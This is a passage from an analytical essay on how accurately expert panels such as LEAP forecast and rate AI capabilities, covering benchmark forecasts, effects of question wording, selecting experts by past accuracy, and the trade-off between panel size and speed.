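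Most of the science questions are also text, the area of AI that experts probably know best. The experts told the OECD that its literacy questions resembled the tasks of existing AI applications, while its numeracy questions were further from what researchers usually worked on. Experts might have done worse in a similar check on numeracy.

### How LEAP's forecasts have turned out

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of larger panels comes from forecasts. In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel of over 300 experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that when the benchmark was introduced, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score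 on those problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, roughly five years ahead of the median forecast.

The benchmark's creators keep adding new problems so that models can't have seen them in training. GPT-5.2's score comes from the set for the third quarter of 2025, and scores on later sets may be lower. But the forecasting question is based on the best score, so the 2026 figure can't be below 33%.

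A reader commented under the Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% is about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. A model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 only about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it is more likely when many models are tested.

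In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the best result that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. The Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had therefore made 84% of the progress that the median expert expected by December, with more than seven months left.

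Both results suggest that the experts were too cautious, but early results are biased in that direction. A new model can show in May that a panel's forecast for December was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until December. The Institute also chose these examples as highlights, and it doesn't appear to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives more complete results from an older tournament, scoring 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022. On three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the results that AI achieved chances of 21 to 44%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the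 superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the participants' mistakes on AI, since they overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The mistakes on AI look like a shared error, which more forecasters of the same kind would not have averaged out.

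Other groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. It describes the typical forecaster as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and worries about the consequences. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also says that forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue growth. The two may describe the same survey, so they may not be separate successes.

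The benchmarks and dates differ, so we can't conclude that worried junior professionals forecast better than LEAP's experts. But people who expect rapid progress may well do better in years of rapid progress. If progress slowed, they would probably all overestimate it. This is another reason to choose experts who disagree about where AI is heading.

The implications for ratings of current AI are much less clear. Someone who knows exactly what today's systems can do may still fail to predict what next year's will do. A single unexpected burst of progress can also cause forecasts to miss on many benchmarks at once. LEAP's record is a reason to check whether capability ratings are similarly cautious, but it is not evidence that they are. The GPT-3.5 results are consistent with some underconfidence on easy questions, but they cover only one model on one small test.

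### Wording and processing

Every member of a panel reads the same question, so a misleading question can affect a panel of 300 as much as a panel of 12. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at that time as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

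The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Experts who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have made faster progress seem more likely.

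One LEAP report author, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, argued that the wording "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, that the panelists are sophisticated enough to understand this, and that other survey questions cover a wider range of outcomes. More scenarios would also have made the survey longer, which lowers the quality of answers. Some people even thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

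This reply shows that the slow scenario has a reasonable meaning, but the wording could still have had an effect. To test this, the Institute would have to give randomly chosen panelists a version with a scenario of little or no progress. The author said that LEAP is running framing tests and will publish more about them.

The critic later objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert might see a 51% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist would choose the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that none would. She would answer 100% if she gave the most likely share, but 51% if she averaged over both possibilities. Only the second answer equals her probability, and the question doesn't make clear which one to give. The author defended the method as a way to reward good forecasts on questions without an objective answer. By December 2025, however, the Institute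 had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The post also mentions a much larger effect in a survey the Institute published in 2023. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the survey asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The LEAP author thinks this problem is specific to very small probabilities, which is probably right. Wording should matter less for ratings in the middle of the scale, but an organiser can't tell how much it matters by trying only one version.

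In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, forecasts were 69 years later when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the year was 2116. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, so the two answers should be close.

Adamczewski's combined analysis added no respondents, but its 50% year is 2073, 26 years later than the usual headline figure. Nearly all of the change came from combining the two questions and taking the median, because his more flexible fit to the answers made little difference. He also looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave either question's figure, six gave only the one for tasks.

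A large shift between surveys is also hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This may be a sensible response to progress or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Repeated surveys of the same people, such as LEAP's, should eventually show who updates their forecasts well.

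### Choosing experts by past accuracy

An organiser could also keep only the experts who have been most accurate so far. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as their recent accuracy, and averaged the estimates of the top five. These averages were accurate across a wide range of conditions in simulations and 90 existing data sets. Averaging everyone's estimates or relying on the single best judge worked well in some settings but poorly in others.

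Selecting the best members can make a panel much more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scored teams of AI forecasting programs against professional human forecasters, with 0 meaning equal performance. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. But selecting experts should help less, because amateur forecasting programs probably vary much more in quality than established AI researchers do.

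A good record of forecasting elections may be weak evidence that someone can judge AI capabilities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had built their records mostly on subjects other than AI. They were about as accurate as the experts across the 38 questions, but did worse on the four AI results described above, to which they gave an average chance of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

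For capability ratings, the best record of an expert's accuracy would come from similar questions on which the organiser has already tested AI. Telling experts apart takes quite a few questions. Suppose two experts have long-run Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.20, and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.25. The worse expert would have the better average score about 22% of the time after 15 questions, and about 6% of the time after 60. The organiser must also judge the chosen experts on new questions, because some of them will have been chosen through luck.

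Selecting experts for accuracy will also produce a panel of optimists if most of the test questions reward confidence in AI. The questions should therefore include plenty about tasks that AI fails.

### Speed

A larger panel usually takes longer to assemble, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The OECD gave its 33 newcomers a month to answer, on top of the time it took to find them. It later recommended shorter time frames in its rating instructions because AI was changing fast. In LEAP's spring survey, METR's best result doubled within 18 days, so people who answered in the last few days could know something the others didn't.

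We can estimate when this delay outweighs the benefit of more experts. With a spread of 15 points, the squared standard error is 18.8 for a panel of 12 and 6.8 for a panel of 33. The difference is 12, or about 3.5 squared. So if the smaller panel's ratings are up to date, the larger panel's are less accurate once AI has improved by more than about 3.5 points since the larger panel's average member answered.

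If ratings rose by 5 points a year, as the OECD's literacy measure did, a delay of about eight months would cancel the larger panel's advantage. At 20 points a year, two months would be enough. If a survey's replies arrived evenly over four months, they would be two months old on average when it closed, so at the faster rate the advantage would already be gone.

If the instructions name the exact systems, as a good comparison of panels requires, early and late answers stay comparable. The answers can still go out of date, and a ministry may receive a precise rating of a model that schools no longer use. The organiser can shorten the delay by recruiting the whole panel first and opening the survey for only a week or two. She can also keep a large panel on call, as LEAP does, though she then has to pay to maintain it between surveys.
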